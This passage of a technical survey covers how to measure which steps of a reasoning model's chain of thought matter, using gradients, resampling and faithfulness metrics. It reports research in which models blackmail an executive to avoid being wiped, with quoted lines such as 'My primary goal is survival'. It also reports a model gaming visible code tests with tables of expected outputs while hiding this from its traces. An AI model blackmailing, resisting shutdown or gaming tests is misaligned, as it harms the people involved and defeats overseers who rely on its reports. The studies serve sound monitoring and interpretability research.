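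One forward pass measures how removing a step affects all later steps. Filling a matrix of influences between steps for a trace of 144 sentences takes about 144 passes, plus one for each unit of the question. The gradient matrix of Nikankin and colleagues needs one backward pass per target step, so it takes about twice as much computation. Gradients are much faster for a single target, but they lose that advantage when every step is a target.

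Wei's group evaluated rankings by removing the top-ranked units together, up to 20% of the earlier text, and measuring the area under the curve of falling log-probability. AttriCoT beat the attention masking of Bogdan and colleagues in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. It won by 3% to 21% on four datasets, but by at most 4% on a set of logic puzzles, where its one loss also occurred. Asking language models to rank the units did much worse, and the comparison included no gradient method. The test favours AttriCoT because both use deletion and log-probabilities, whereas the masking method measures the KL divergence between whole distributions.

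A second version of AttriCoT added as many random pairs as there were units, which changed the area by about 1% at most. This is weak evidence that redundancy is unimportant, because so few random pairs would miss most duplicated steps. With 100 units there are 4,950 pairs, and 100 random pairs cover only 2% of them.

The scores also show that dependence on the question is high in the first steps of a response, falls, and usually peaks again between 50% and 80% of the way through. Wei's group think the model is checking its result against the question at that point, but they have not yet confirmed this.

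### Keeping the end of the trace

Token position is a hard baseline for importance scores to beat. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) tested this in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* by shortening finished traces. They deleted the boxed answer, kept a fixed share of the tokens, and asked the model to answer from the remaining text. Their scorers used surprisal (the negative log-probability of a token), entropy and attention. Some versions scored only what they call content, which is every token except connectives and formatting.

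They then repeated the test after deleting the last sentence and any other statement of the correct answer. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K when half of the tokens remain.

| Tokens kept | R1-Distill 1.5B | Without restated answers | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Without restated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.5% | 41.2% | 68.8% | 49.5% |
| Last half | 75.1% | 39.1% | 67.7% | 48.5% |
| Random continuous block | 61.6% | 40.5% | 33.8% | 24.2% |
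| Random scattered tokens | 38.7% | 12.4% | 17.8% | 12.2% |
| Highest content surprisal | 52.0% | 12.0% | 39.7% | 14.8% |
| Most attention received | 25.3% | 16.5% | 11.5% | 11.1% |
| Highest surprisal | 20.2% | 8.3% | 25.8% | 6.9% |

Keeping only the last half of the trace worked better than choosing what to keep with any of the scorers, and almost as well as keeping the full trace. Much of this came from the model copying the answer from the text that was kept. For the R1-Distill model, the last half still contained the correct answer in 83% of traces, compared with 84% for the full trace.

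Without the restated answers, the last half of the trace was no better than a random block for R1-Distill. For the Qwen model it was still twice as good as a random block, so the end of those traces seems to contain useful calculations as well as the answer. With the restated answers removed, no scorer beat a random continuous block in any of the five settings. The scorers pick tokens from all over the trace, and the model may be unable to use these fragments, even if each token was important in its original place.

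The text matching used to delete restated answers missed paraphrases and removed some genuine final calculations. The results come from models with 1.5 billion parameters, and longer traces from stronger models may behave differently.

None of the scorers used gradients, so it is unknown whether a saliency score would have beaten these controls. Keeping the tokens with the highest gradient norms would also produce scattered fragments and face the same difficulty. Scoring whole sentences or segments keeps more of the text continuous. A fair test of either method would first remove steps that state the answer, as Nikankin's group did before their search, and then compare the kept text with the last part of the trace and with a random block of the same length.

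## Checking scores by rewriting a step and regenerating the rest

A step can affect the answer by changing what the model writes next. Tests on a fixed trace can't measure this effect. To measure it, one replaces the step with another the model might have written, lets the model continue to a new answer, and repeats this many times.

### The procedure

1. Cut the trace just before the step and let the model write $N$ continuations. Each one starts with a new step in place of the old one.
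2. Cut the trace just after the step and let the model write another $N$ continuations.
3. Extract the final answers and compare the two distributions.
4. If the question is what happens without the step's content, drop the continuations from the first set whose new step means the same as the old one.

The continuations sampled after one step can also be used as the ones sampled before the next, so each boundary between steps needs only one set. The sampling settings should match those that produced the trace.

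The simplest comparison uses one chosen answer. Let $V$ be the probability of reaching it from just before the step, and $Q$ the probability from just after. Du and colleagues define the importance of a step as the difference, which reinforcement learning calls the advantage:

$$A = Q - V$$

The chosen answer can be the correct one or the one the original trace reached. Bogdan and colleagues instead compare whole answer distributions, using the KL divergence of the distribution without the step from the distribution with it.

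### An example with 100 continuations

Suppose the correct answer to a counting problem is 36, and one step of the trace reads "Let me count the even and odd cases separately." Here are invented results:

| Continuations | Answer 36 | Answer 32 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step kept | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Step rewritten | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Rewritten with the same meaning | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Rewritten with a different meaning | 28 | 32 | 60 |

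The advantage is $0.80 - 0.60 = 0.20$. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.063$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.32. The step probably helps, but 200 continuations can't distinguish a small effect from a large one.

In 40 of the 100 rewritten continuations, the model proposed the same split again. Those runs say little about what happens without it. Using only the other 60, the difference is $0.80 - 0.47 = 0.33$, with an interval from about 0.18 to 0.48. Du's group derive the relation between the two figures. If $\pi$ is the probability that the model writes the same step again, then $V$ is a weighted average of $Q$ and the success rate after any other step, $Q_{\text{other}}$:

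$$V = \pi Q + (1 - \pi)\, Q_{\text{other}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q - Q_{\text{other}} = \frac{A}{1 - \pi}$$

In the example, $0.20 / 0.60 = 0.33$. The filtered comparison becomes unreliable when the model usually writes the same step again. If it does so 95 times out of 100, only five continuations remain, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates vary a lot when fewer than about ten remain.

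The KL divergence in the example is about 0.10 before filtering and 0.27 after. It is harder to interpret than the advantage because it doesn't show the direction of a change and it counts shifts between two wrong answers. Since it can't be negative, sampling noise pushes it upward. Two sets of 100 continuations drawn from the same distribution would have an average divergence of about 0.01 with two possible answers, and about 0.05 with six fairly common ones. The divergence is infinite if an answer appears only in the rewritten runs, unless one adds a small count to every answer.

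### Plans and calculations

For *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH. They chose ten problems the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, then took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The selection matters because no step can raise the success rate on a problem the model always solves. They sampled 100 continuations per condition.

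The study filtered the replacements with a small model that turns each sentence into a vector. Two sentences counted as different in meaning if the cosine similarity of their vectors was below 0.8. This threshold was the median similarity between original sentences and their replacements, so about half of all replacements count as different by construction. Replacements differed fairly often for plans and expressions of doubt, and less often for calculations.

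Sentences that state a plan or manage uncertainty, such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier", had more influence on the final answer than calculations or recalled facts. Calculations were the most common type, at 33% of sentences, compared with 16% for plans and 14% for uncertainty. Repeating the experiment on the same problems with R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave the same pattern. Ten problems are a small sample, but agreement between two models makes it less likely that the result is specific to one of them.

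In the trace about the base-16 number 66666, resampling showed that the model's chance of success fell from the sixth sentence to the twelfth. Switching to decimal in the thirteenth sentence reversed the decline. Forcing the model to answer at that point doesn't reveal the change, because the model hasn't yet done the conversion.

Resampling can also measure a sentence's effect on later text. Bogdan's group compared how often a later sentence, or one with a similar meaning, appeared with and without the earlier sentence. In a problem about counting digits in page numbers, the plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the chance of the sentence "Starting with the 4's." by 0.39. A sentence that totalled the 4s lowered the chance of a later recheck by 0.22.

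The group compared these effects with two measures taken from the model's internals:

| Measure | Average rank correlation with resampling |
|---|---|
| Attention that a sentence receives from "receiver heads" | 0.22 |
| Effect of masking attention to a sentence | 0.20 |

Receiver heads are attention heads (parallel units within each attention layer) that focus on a few earlier sentences. They attended mostly to sentences expressing plans, uncertainty or self-checking, and very little to calculations. This broadly matches the resampling results, except that self-checking sentences had fairly low importance for the answer under resampling. A sentence's position also confounds the attention measure.

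Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, but neither measure could replace resampling for ranking individual sentences. Both correlations also concern effects on later sentences, so they don't show how well either measure would predict effects on the final answer.

### Steps that come back

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single trace is not enough to explain a reasoning model, because the model could have written many others. In one of their tests, Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job applicant. When a trace contains "Therefore, the answer is no", the decision is no 99% of the time. But the sentence itself has almost no effect, because the earlier text has already settled the decision.

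A single replacement can also underestimate a step. If the model drops a plan in the tenth sentence and writes it again in the twelfth, the answer may not change even though the plan is essential. Macar and colleagues therefore keep removing it:

1. Resample from the sentence and find the closest match to it in the new text.
2. If the match is close enough, resample again from that point.
3. Stop when no close match appears, and count the rounds.

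They call the count the sentence's *resilience*. They then measure importance using only continuations in which nothing similar appears anywhere.

They applied this to a test scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that a company plans to wipe it, and that the executive responsible is having an affair. For each of four large models, they took 20 traces that led to blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds of replacement, and removing them barely changed the outcome (a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). All types of sentence looked about equally important after a single replacement, but plans stood out as more important once the content was fully absent.

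A drawback of this stricter filter is that it selects continuations by what happens later in them. A trace that never mentions threatening the executive is unlikely to end in blackmail, regardless of why the threat is missing. Some of the high importance of plans may therefore come from the measure itself. The low importance of self-preservation is harder to explain this way.

The effect of a replacement also depends on where the text comes from. Macar's group inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into traces. Some were handwritten or came from other traces, and the model itself produced the rest at that point in the trace. In the blackmail scenario, the model's own sentences changed the outcome much more than the others did. Handwritten sentences had no effect on the text immediately afterwards in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for the model's own.

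On MATH, handwritten sentences had no immediate effect in 9.2% of cases, compared with 32.3% for the model's own sentences, but the model's own had a slightly larger average effect. Changing a number by hand may therefore be a reasonable test in mathematics, but we may learn little about how the model makes decisions from a handwritten objection to a plan.

Replacing one sentence at a time can miss an influence that is spread across many sentences. For each of 40 multiple-choice questions, the group took a trace that the model wrote after seeing a hint towards a wrong answer. They copied progressively longer openings of the trace into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations from each. The model chose the hinted answer more often as the copied part grew, usually with no large jump at any one sentence. Testing the sentences separately would show only a small effect for each,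 even though together they changed the answer.

### How often one step changes the outcome

Du and colleagues measured the advantage of every step in a much larger set of traces. They took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks and generated ten responses per problem with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They split the responses at blank lines and sampled 50 continuations from each cut.

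Fifty continuations per step are too few to judge steps one at a time. In the worst case, comparing two sets of 50 reliably detects only differences of about 0.28 or more in the probability of reaching the answer, and detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 392 continuations per set. Testing hundreds of steps separately also produces many false alarms. Du's group instead assume that the probability stays level for a while and then jumps. They find the jumps by pooling the continuations on either side, so 25 steps provide 1,250 continuations.

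They call a step consequential if it changes the probability by more than 0.1, with at least 95% confidence, and if they can locate the change at exactly that step. To check the method, they split the continuations at random into two halves. Between 97% and 99% of the steps selected with one half also passed on the other. When they tested each step separately instead, only 10% to 36% did.

Consequential steps were rare in Qwen3-1.7B, making up about 1.8% of steps with thinking mode off and about 0.5% with it on. Thinking mode makes the model write a long trace before responding, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer consequential steps per trace. The thinking traces for AIME, a set of competition problems, had a median of about 300 steps, and 0.5% of 300 is one or two steps.

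These figures are probably underestimates. In simulations, the method found 96% of jumps of 0.3 but only about half of jumps of 0.15. It also isn't designed for gradual change, which seems to be common with thinking mode on. When the thinking model gave a wrong answer, the probability of a wrong answer had climbed gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%.

The outcome was also often nearly settled before the reasoning began. With thinking mode on, 61% of responses were more likely than not to end correctly from every point in the trace, compared with 24% with it off. A cue in the prompt can have a similar effect. Du's group asked the thinking model to judge 100 posts about personal conflicts. A consequential step appeared in 58% of its responses, but only 15% when the prompt mentioned an expert's opinion.

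The group also scored language models that tried to pick out the consequential steps from the text alone. Some were only prompted, while others, called critics, were trained on measured advantages. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly the share of consequential steps for a random one. The ceiling in the table accounts for measurement noise.

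| Ranking | Traces with wrong answers | Traces with correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained critics | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Estimated ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |

These results are for the better critics on problems similar to their training data. Without training, the best model scored 0.065 over all traces, compared with about 0.02 for a random ranking. Consequential steps may be easier to find in traces with wrong answers partly because the consequential step is often the one that states the answer. On correct traces, only 8% to 16% of the steps in the critics' top 0.5% by confidence were consequential.

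### What gradients would be expected to miss

None of these three studies compared a gradient score with resampling. Bogdan's and Du's groups mention gradient methods only as related work. Nikankin and colleagues did test gradient scores, but they deleted steps and sampled answers after a phrase that forces the model to answer, so the model never rewrote its reasoning. Li and colleagues pair a gradient score with a score from masking single tokens, which also leaves the later text unchanged.

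The likely disagreements between gradient scores and regeneration over whole steps in long traces are therefore only theoretical predictions. If the target is the final answer, gradient scores should undervalue early plans. A plan affects the answer mainly through the text it leads the model to write, and the gradient is computed with that text held fixed, so it misses most of the plan's effect. Gradient scores should also undervalue "Wait" when it starts a successful correction, for the same reason.

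Gradient saliency should overvalue late calculations, because the model can copy a result directly from them when it answers, but would often redo the same calculation if they were resampled. In the base-16 trace, a gradient map should score the late sentence that computes 19 above the thirteenth sentence, which caused the conversion. This prediction is only about their order, since both scores might be tiny if the model is already certain of 19.

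Two results mentioned earlier also suggest this. Calculations ranked highest when Bogdan's group forced the model to answer immediately, and masking attention in a fixed trace agreed only weakly with resampling. But neither result involves gradients, and masking differs from a gradient score in ways that could affect how well it agrees with resampling.

Most steps have no measurable effect under resampling, so a direct test that used a rank correlation over all steps would mostly compare the saliency scores with noise. Counting how many consequential steps are among the top-scoring 5% would be more informative, especially if the count were repeated with steps ranked by position and by length. Splitting the continuations into halves and estimating the effects from each half shows how much agreement is possible. If the two sets of estimates have a correlation of only 0.3, a correlation of 0.2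 with a saliency score is fairly good. Comparing the average ranks of plans and calculations under both methods would test the predicted bias.

### The cost in generated tokens

Macar and colleagues name computation as the main limitation of resampling. The average trace in *Thought Anchors* has 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. If a continuation is about as long as the part of the trace it replaces, it averages 2,104 tokens. The total is then

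$$144 \times 100 \times 2104 \approx 30 \text{ million tokens}$$

for one trace, or about 600 million for all 20. A gradient map takes about as much computation as three forward passes over the trace, or roughly 12,600 tokens' worth, which makes resampling about 2,400 times as expensive. Using 50 continuations halves the cost. Using the 392 that Du's group calculate for an effect of 0.1 raises it to about 119 million tokens.

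Resampling at every token takes far more compute. With 100 continuations per token, the same trace would take about 890 million tokens, and the estimates could still be too noisy. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) explains that the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the effect size. If a step's effect is spread evenly over its $m$ tokens, each token has $1/m$ of the effect and needs about $m^2$ times as many continuations as the step. The sentences here average 29 tokens, so each token would need about 850 times as many continuations as a sentence.

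A step's effect may depend mostly on a few of its tokens. Bogdan's group list, among earlier methods, resampling at "fork" tokens, where the choice of one token can change how the text continues. It makes sense to look for forks where the model divides its probability between several tokens, because if a token has a probability of 0.99, the model will write it again in about 99 of 100 continuations.

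For steps, one can first cut the example trace at every tenth sentence, which takes about 3 million tokens, and then add cuts wherever the distribution of answers changes. This coarse search will miss two opposite changes that cancel within the same ten sentences. Using gradient scores to choose where to cut would take even less computation, but if those scores do undervalue early plans, the search would skip some of the steps that resampling is best at finding.

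## Measuring how much an answer depends on the written reasoning

Someone monitoring a reasoning model may want to know whether an answer depended on the reasoning trace. Suppose adding the line "A professor thinks the answer is B" to a question changes the model's answer from C to B, but the trace never mentions the professor. The hint may have changed the answer directly, with little effect from the trace. Or it may have biased the reasoning towards B, and that reasoning then led to the answer.

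### Shares of the gradient

Jia and colleagues try to separate these cases by adding up gradient norms over whole parts of the text. Let $Q$ be the question tokens, including any hint, $C$ the trace tokens and $A$ the answer tokens. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the answer loss with respect to the embedding of token $t$, the two measures are

$$\text{Grad-DE} = \frac{\sum_{t \in Q} \lVert g_t \rVert_2}{\sum_{t \in Q \cup C \cup A} \lVert g_t \rVert_2}, \qquad \text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{\sum_{t \in C} \lVert g_t \rVert_2}{\sum_{t \in Q \cup C \cup A} \lVert g_t \rVert_2}$$

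Grad-DE (direct effect) is the question's share of the total norm, and a high value suggests that the answer bypasses the trace. Grad-Nec (necessity) is the trace's share, and a high value suggests that the answer depends on the trace.

Here are invented figures for the question with the professor's hint:

| Text | Tokens | Average norm | Total norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 5 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Rest of the question | 20 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
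| Trace | 100 | 0.04 | 4.0 |
| Answer | 2 | 0.50 | 1.0 |

Grad-DE is $5.0/10.0 = 0.50$ and Grad-Nec is $4.0/10.0 = 0.40$. The remaining 0.10 is the answer's own share, because its first token helps the model predict its second. When the answer is a whole computer program, this share may be large, which can lower both Grad-DE and Grad-Nec.

Scaling all the norms equally doesn't change the shares. Using shares therefore removes the simplest effect of saturation, which is that every gradient shrinks when the model is confident.

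Despite its name, Grad-DE also measures indirect influence, because like other gradient scores it includes routes through the internal vectors at trace positions. This is arguably an advantage, since a reader of the trace can't see a hint that travels in those vectors. But Grad-DE also counts harmless influences, such as an instruction to reply with a single letter, so in the example the hint's share of 0.30 is a better measure of the hint's influence than the question's total of 0.50.

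Absorption affects both measures. If the trace ends with "so the answer is B", Grad-Nec may be high even if the hint had determined the answer before the reasoning began.

### The masking measures and the test on GPQA

Jia's group also measure dependence by blocking attention. If the answer can't attend to the question, the model's answer distribution is $p(a \mid c)$, and if it can't attend to the trace, the distribution is $p(a \mid x)$. They compare each with the normal distribution using the KL divergence:

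$$\text{KL-DE} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(a \mid x, c)\,\Vert\, p(a \mid c)\big), \qquad \text{KL-Nec} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(a \mid x, c)\,\Vert\, p(a \mid x)\big)$$

KL-DE misses a hint carried in the trace's internal vectors, because the trace can still attend to the question. Another measure is the entropy of a separate language model's answer distribution given the trace. Low entropy means the trace contains enough information to determine the answer.

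One test of the measures compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. It used only cases where adding a hint changed the model's answer. Four language models then judged whether each reasoning trace acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B acknowledged it in 89.4% of cases and the DeepSeek model in 54.3%, so if the other measures are valid, they should also rate Qwen3-8B as more faithful.

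Qwen3-8B had a lower Grad-DE, a higher Grad-Nec and a lower entropy, as expected. KL-Nec ranked the models in the wrong order, because removing the trace changed Qwen3-8B's answers less. All these differences were statistically significant.

### Divergences when the answer is nearly certain

Jia and colleagues prefer the gradient measures partly because they suspect divergences are unreliable when a model is nearly certain. In a model they had trained to repair code, KL-DE depended strongly but not monotonically on the entropy of the answer, while Grad-DE changed much more smoothly. They suggest that comparing two sharply peaked distributions is unstable, so a large KL-DE need not mean that the model bypassed its trace.

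The same drop in logit difference can produce very different KL divergences, depending on how certain the model was beforehand. Suppose there are two possible answers, and blocking the question lowers the logit difference between them by 2. If the difference falls from 1 to −1, the probability of the first answer drops from 0.73 to 0.27 and the KL divergence is 0.46. If it falls from 8 to 6, the probability hardly changes and the divergence is about 0.0015, roughly 300 times smaller.

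This explanation concerns KL-DE in the code-repair model. For the reversed KL-Nec on GPQA, Jia's group say only that the measure seems to have some bias. Comparing examples with similar answer entropy, or measuring changes in logit differences, would show whether certainty is responsible there too. A smooth curve also doesn't show that Grad-DE is accurate, since a measure that returned 0.3 for every example would produce an even smoother one.

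### Two models give one ordering

A measure unrelated to faithfulness would still put two models in the right order half the time. The significance tests don't rule out such a chance match, because they show only that the models differ on each measure. Grad-DE and Grad-Nec also don't confirm the order independently, since they are shares of the same total.

The two models differ in size and training as well as in how often they acknowledge hints, but they are similarly capable on such questions. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives scores of 62.0 for Qwen3-8B and 59.1 for the DeepSeek model on the GPQA-Diamond subset.

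The test would be much stronger with more models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured acknowledgement in 12 reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Six of those models have 32 billion parameters or fewer, so computing their gradients is feasible. A measure unrelated to acknowledgement would have only a 1 in 720 chance of ranking all six in order of their acknowledgement rates.

The acknowledgement rates also depend on the judge. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The gap on GPQA was 35 points, so a different judge probably wouldn't reverse it.

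A different hint might give a different result. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested larger models from the same two families on GPQA. When the hint was in the question's metadata, Qwen3-32B had an acknowledgement score of 0.44 and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had 0.17. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the scores were 0.42 and 0.43.

### Longer traces have larger shares

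Adding up norms gives longer traces higher totals, just as it does for longer steps, even if the extra tokens are filler. If the trace in the invented example were 40% longer with the same average norm, its total would rise from 4.0 to 5.6. Grad-Nec would rise from 0.40 to 0.48 and Grad-DE would fall from 0.50 to 0.43, even though the hint's gradients would be unchanged.

Qwen3-8B may well have written the longer traces on GPQA. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) reports average output lengths for it and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on other tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote 35% to 42% more on three sets of competition problems (on AIME 2024, 9,507 tokens against 7,053), but less on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests (300 tokens against 375). If the pattern on hard problems carries over to GPQA, length alone would push both gradient measures in the direction that Jia and colleagues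 found, because the formulas don't correct for length.

A simple correction is to compare the average norm per token. In the example, this average is 0.20 for question tokens and 0.04 for trace tokens, and the five-to-one ratio stays the same when the trace grows. However, averaging would make a long calculation look unimportant if its influence were spread thinly over many tokens that the answer needs.

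Matching traces by length avoids having to choose between totals and averages. One would pair traces from the two models that answer the same question in about the same number of tokens, then compare their shares. If Qwen3-8B still had the lower Grad-DE, length couldn't explain the difference.

Comparing traces within one model would be even better. The DeepSeek model acknowledged the hint in 54.3% of cases, which gives two groups of nearly equal size. If the traces with an acknowledgment had a higher Grad-Nec than traces of similar length without one, differences between models couldn't explain the gap.

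### Acknowledging a hint and depending on the trace

The GPQA test has a more basic weakness. Acknowledgement is about what the trace mentions, while Grad-Nec is supposed to measure whether the answer depends on the trace, and either can occur without the other.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured dependence by swapping questions and traces. Let $x$ and $x_h$ be the question without and with the hint, $c$ and $c_h$ the traces that the model writes for each, and $p$ the probability of the hinted answer. The hint's two effects are

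$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{through the trace} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

Suppose $p(x, c) = 0.10$. Adding the hint while keeping the old trace raises $p$ to 0.25, so the direct effect is 0.15. Leaving out the hint but inserting the trace generated with it raises $p$ from 0.10 to 0.60, so the effect through the trace is 0.50. Most of the hint's influence then passes through the trace, whether or not the trace mentions the hint.

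They applied this to traces that didn't mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, its effect through the trace was significant for all three small models on every task. The direct effect was generally larger for hints in metadata, which simply state the answer. For Qwen3-32B, the metadata hint's effect through the trace was negative, so the trace reduced the hint's influence on the answer.

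The same thing seems to happen in the DeepSeek model from the GPQA test. It appears to be the model that Macar and colleagues led towards hinted answers using copied traces that never mentioned the hint. In some of the 45.7% of cases that count against the model, the answer may therefore have depended heavily on the trace.

Results from Lewis-Lim and colleagues matter for interpreting the reversed KL-Nec. They found that models trained on a stronger model's traces, such as the DeepSeek model, changed their initial answer after reasoning in 65% of cases. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, including Qwen3-32B, did so in 24% of cases. When a hint changed the answer of these reinforcement-trained models, their confidence in the hinted answer was usually high before the trace began and stayed high, even if the trace acknowledged the hint.

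If Qwen3-8B behaves this way, its answers do depend less on its traces, and KL-Nec ordered the two models correctly. But other results from the same study make this less certain. On GPQA without hints, reasoning raised accuracy by 21 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and by 23 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which suggests that these two models depend on their traces about equally.

KL-Nec and Grad-Nec can also disagree when both are accurate. Suppose a model given a hinted question would answer B with probability 0.95 without a trace. It writes a trace that ends in "so the answer is B" and then answers B with probability 0.99. Removing the trace changes little, so KL-Nec is about 0.02. But Grad-Nec can be high, because when the trace is present the model copies B from the last line. KL-Nec measures whether the model would give much the same answer without the trace, while Grad-Nec measures which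 text the answer is sensitive to once the trace exists.

Swapping texts would be an independent check on both. *CASE* (2026) has a language model rewrite the question while keeping the trace the same, then counts how often the answer changes. It also changes the trace while keeping the question the same. If Grad-DE works, it should be higher in examples where changing only the question changes the answer.

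### Training that shifts the shares

Jia and colleagues also tried to make models depend more on their traces. They used a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each prompt and favours those with above-average rewards. They kept the sampling and rewards unchanged and altered only the step that updates the weights:

| Method | Change to the update |
|---|---|
| Update mask | The answer can't attend to the question |
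| Gradient mask | Attention works normally, but no gradient flows back from the answer to the question through it |
| CoT Gradient | Only trace positions contribute directly to the weight changes |
| FACT | The model learns to cope with small, harmful changes to the question's vectors |

In the first task, a one-billion-parameter Gemma model solved arithmetic problems with hints that were correct 75% of the time. As ordinary training progressed, the model followed wrong hints more often but seldom mentioned them. All four methods made it mention hints much more often, lowered Grad-DE and raised Grad-Nec. CoT Gradient shifted these two shares most clearly and gave the highest accuracy when the hint was wrong.

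Jia's group also ran a check on this task that doesn't use gradients. They changed the hint's value in either the question or the trace and compared the effects on the answer. Under ordinary training, changing the question increasingly had the larger effect. Under every other method except FACT, changing the trace consistently had about as much effect or more. This is better evidence than the GPQA test that a shift in the gradient shares reflects a change in what the answer depends on.

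The second task rewarded a four-billion-parameter Gemma model for repairing code so that it passed a set of visible tests. Under every method, the model learned to pass nearly all of them, often by writing a table of the expected outputs, but it passed only about 32% of hidden tests. This trick was almost never visible in the model's reasoning traces after ordinary training or training with the gradient mask. It was visible much more often with the other three methods, which also lowered Grad-DE. A 12-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

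These experiments partly answer the objection about two models, because they compare several versions of one model. FACT is weak evidence, though, because it trains the model to be insensitive to changes in the question's embeddings. Grad-DE measures nearly the same thing, so we would expect it to fall. Trace length could also have changed during training. In the code task, a trace that reveals the trick contains a draft of the table, which adds tokens and gives the model something to copy when it answers.

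In the third task, Jia's group trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on general mathematics without hints, comparing only ordinary training and CoT Gradient, and then added wrong hints at test time. Both versions were equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. Among the responses that followed a hint, the version trained with CoT Gradient mentioned it at least implicitly about 90% of the time, while mentions became rarer under ordinary training. CoT Gradient also lowered Grad-DE and raised Grad-Nec, including among the responses that followed a hint. Since it didn't make the model follow wrong hints less often, a lower Grad-DE doesn't mean that a hint has less influence on the answer.

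## Using saliency to assign credit during training

Reasoning models learn largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes a trace and an answer, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The reward doesn't show which of the thousands of tokens helped, a difficulty called the credit assignment problem. Several groups now divide the credit by using saliency scores to set how strongly a model learns from each token of its own responses. MIST, GoGI and the segment selection of Wang and colleagues instead used scores to choose text for a model to imitate.

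### One reward for every token

A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples $G$ responses to the same question and compares their rewards. The advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If two of four responses are correct, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so correct responses have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones have −1. Training then makes the tokens in correct responses more probable and the tokens in wrong ones less probable. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that every token in a response gets the same advantage, so filler is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

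The saliency methods multiply the advantage by a weight $w_t$ for each token. Li and colleagues do this in a method called OAR (Outcome-grounded Advantage Reshaping). They take the logarithm of one plus each score and rescale the results to run from 0 to 1 within the response. With a threshold $\tau$ and a boost $\beta$, a scaled score $s$ becomes

$$\omega(s) = \begin{cases} s/\tau & \text{if } s < \tau \\ 1 + \beta\,\dfrac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau} & \text{if } s \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

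Finally, they multiply all the weights by a constant so that they average 1. Here is the calculation for five tokens with invented scores, using their settings of $\tau = 0.4$ and $\beta = 2$:

| | So | 340 | + | 68 | = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled score | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Weight before rescaling | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Final weight | 0 | 1.54 | 0.38 | 2.31 | 0.77 |

In a correct response with an advantage of +1, "68" now has an advantage of 2.31 and "So" has an advantage of 0. In a wrong response, the same weights would train the model to avoid "68" most strongly. The weights add up to 5, as they do in plain GRPO.

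### OAR and its replacement test

OAR has two versions. OAR-P replaces each token in turn with padding and measures the KL divergence between the answer distributions before and after. OAR-G estimates these effects with one backward pass, using the noise-based gradient times input described earlier.

To check the scores, Li and colleagues took correct traces from Qwen2.5-7B and replaced a token with the model's second most probable choice at that position. The model then regenerated the rest of the trace, always picking the most probable token. A token counted as decisive if the new answer was wrong. Over 500 traces, the group measured what share of the decisive tokens were among each method's top-scoring tokens. This share was highest for OAR-P at every cut-off, and it was substantially higher for OAR-G than for entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next token.

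This is one of the few comparisons of a gradient score with regenerated reasoning, and the result is encouraging for single tokens. But the test is biased against entropy. The second choice for "So" may be "Thus", which changes nothing, while the second choice for a digit is usually a wrong digit. Tokens the model is sure of therefore tend to get the most damaging replacements, and entropy ranks these tokens lowest. Comparing the recall with that of a rule that only picks out digits would show how much the gradient adds. A single continuation also either succeeds or fails, so the test can't measure how much a token changes the chance of success.

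The next table gives average results after training with each type of weight.

| Weights | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (plain GRPO) | 51.3 | 57.3 | 47.8 |
| Random | 51.1 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| Entropy | 52.5 | 57.9 | 48.9 |
| OAR-G | 53.2 | 59.2 | 49.2 |
| OAR-P | 53.7 | 59.5 | 49.7 |

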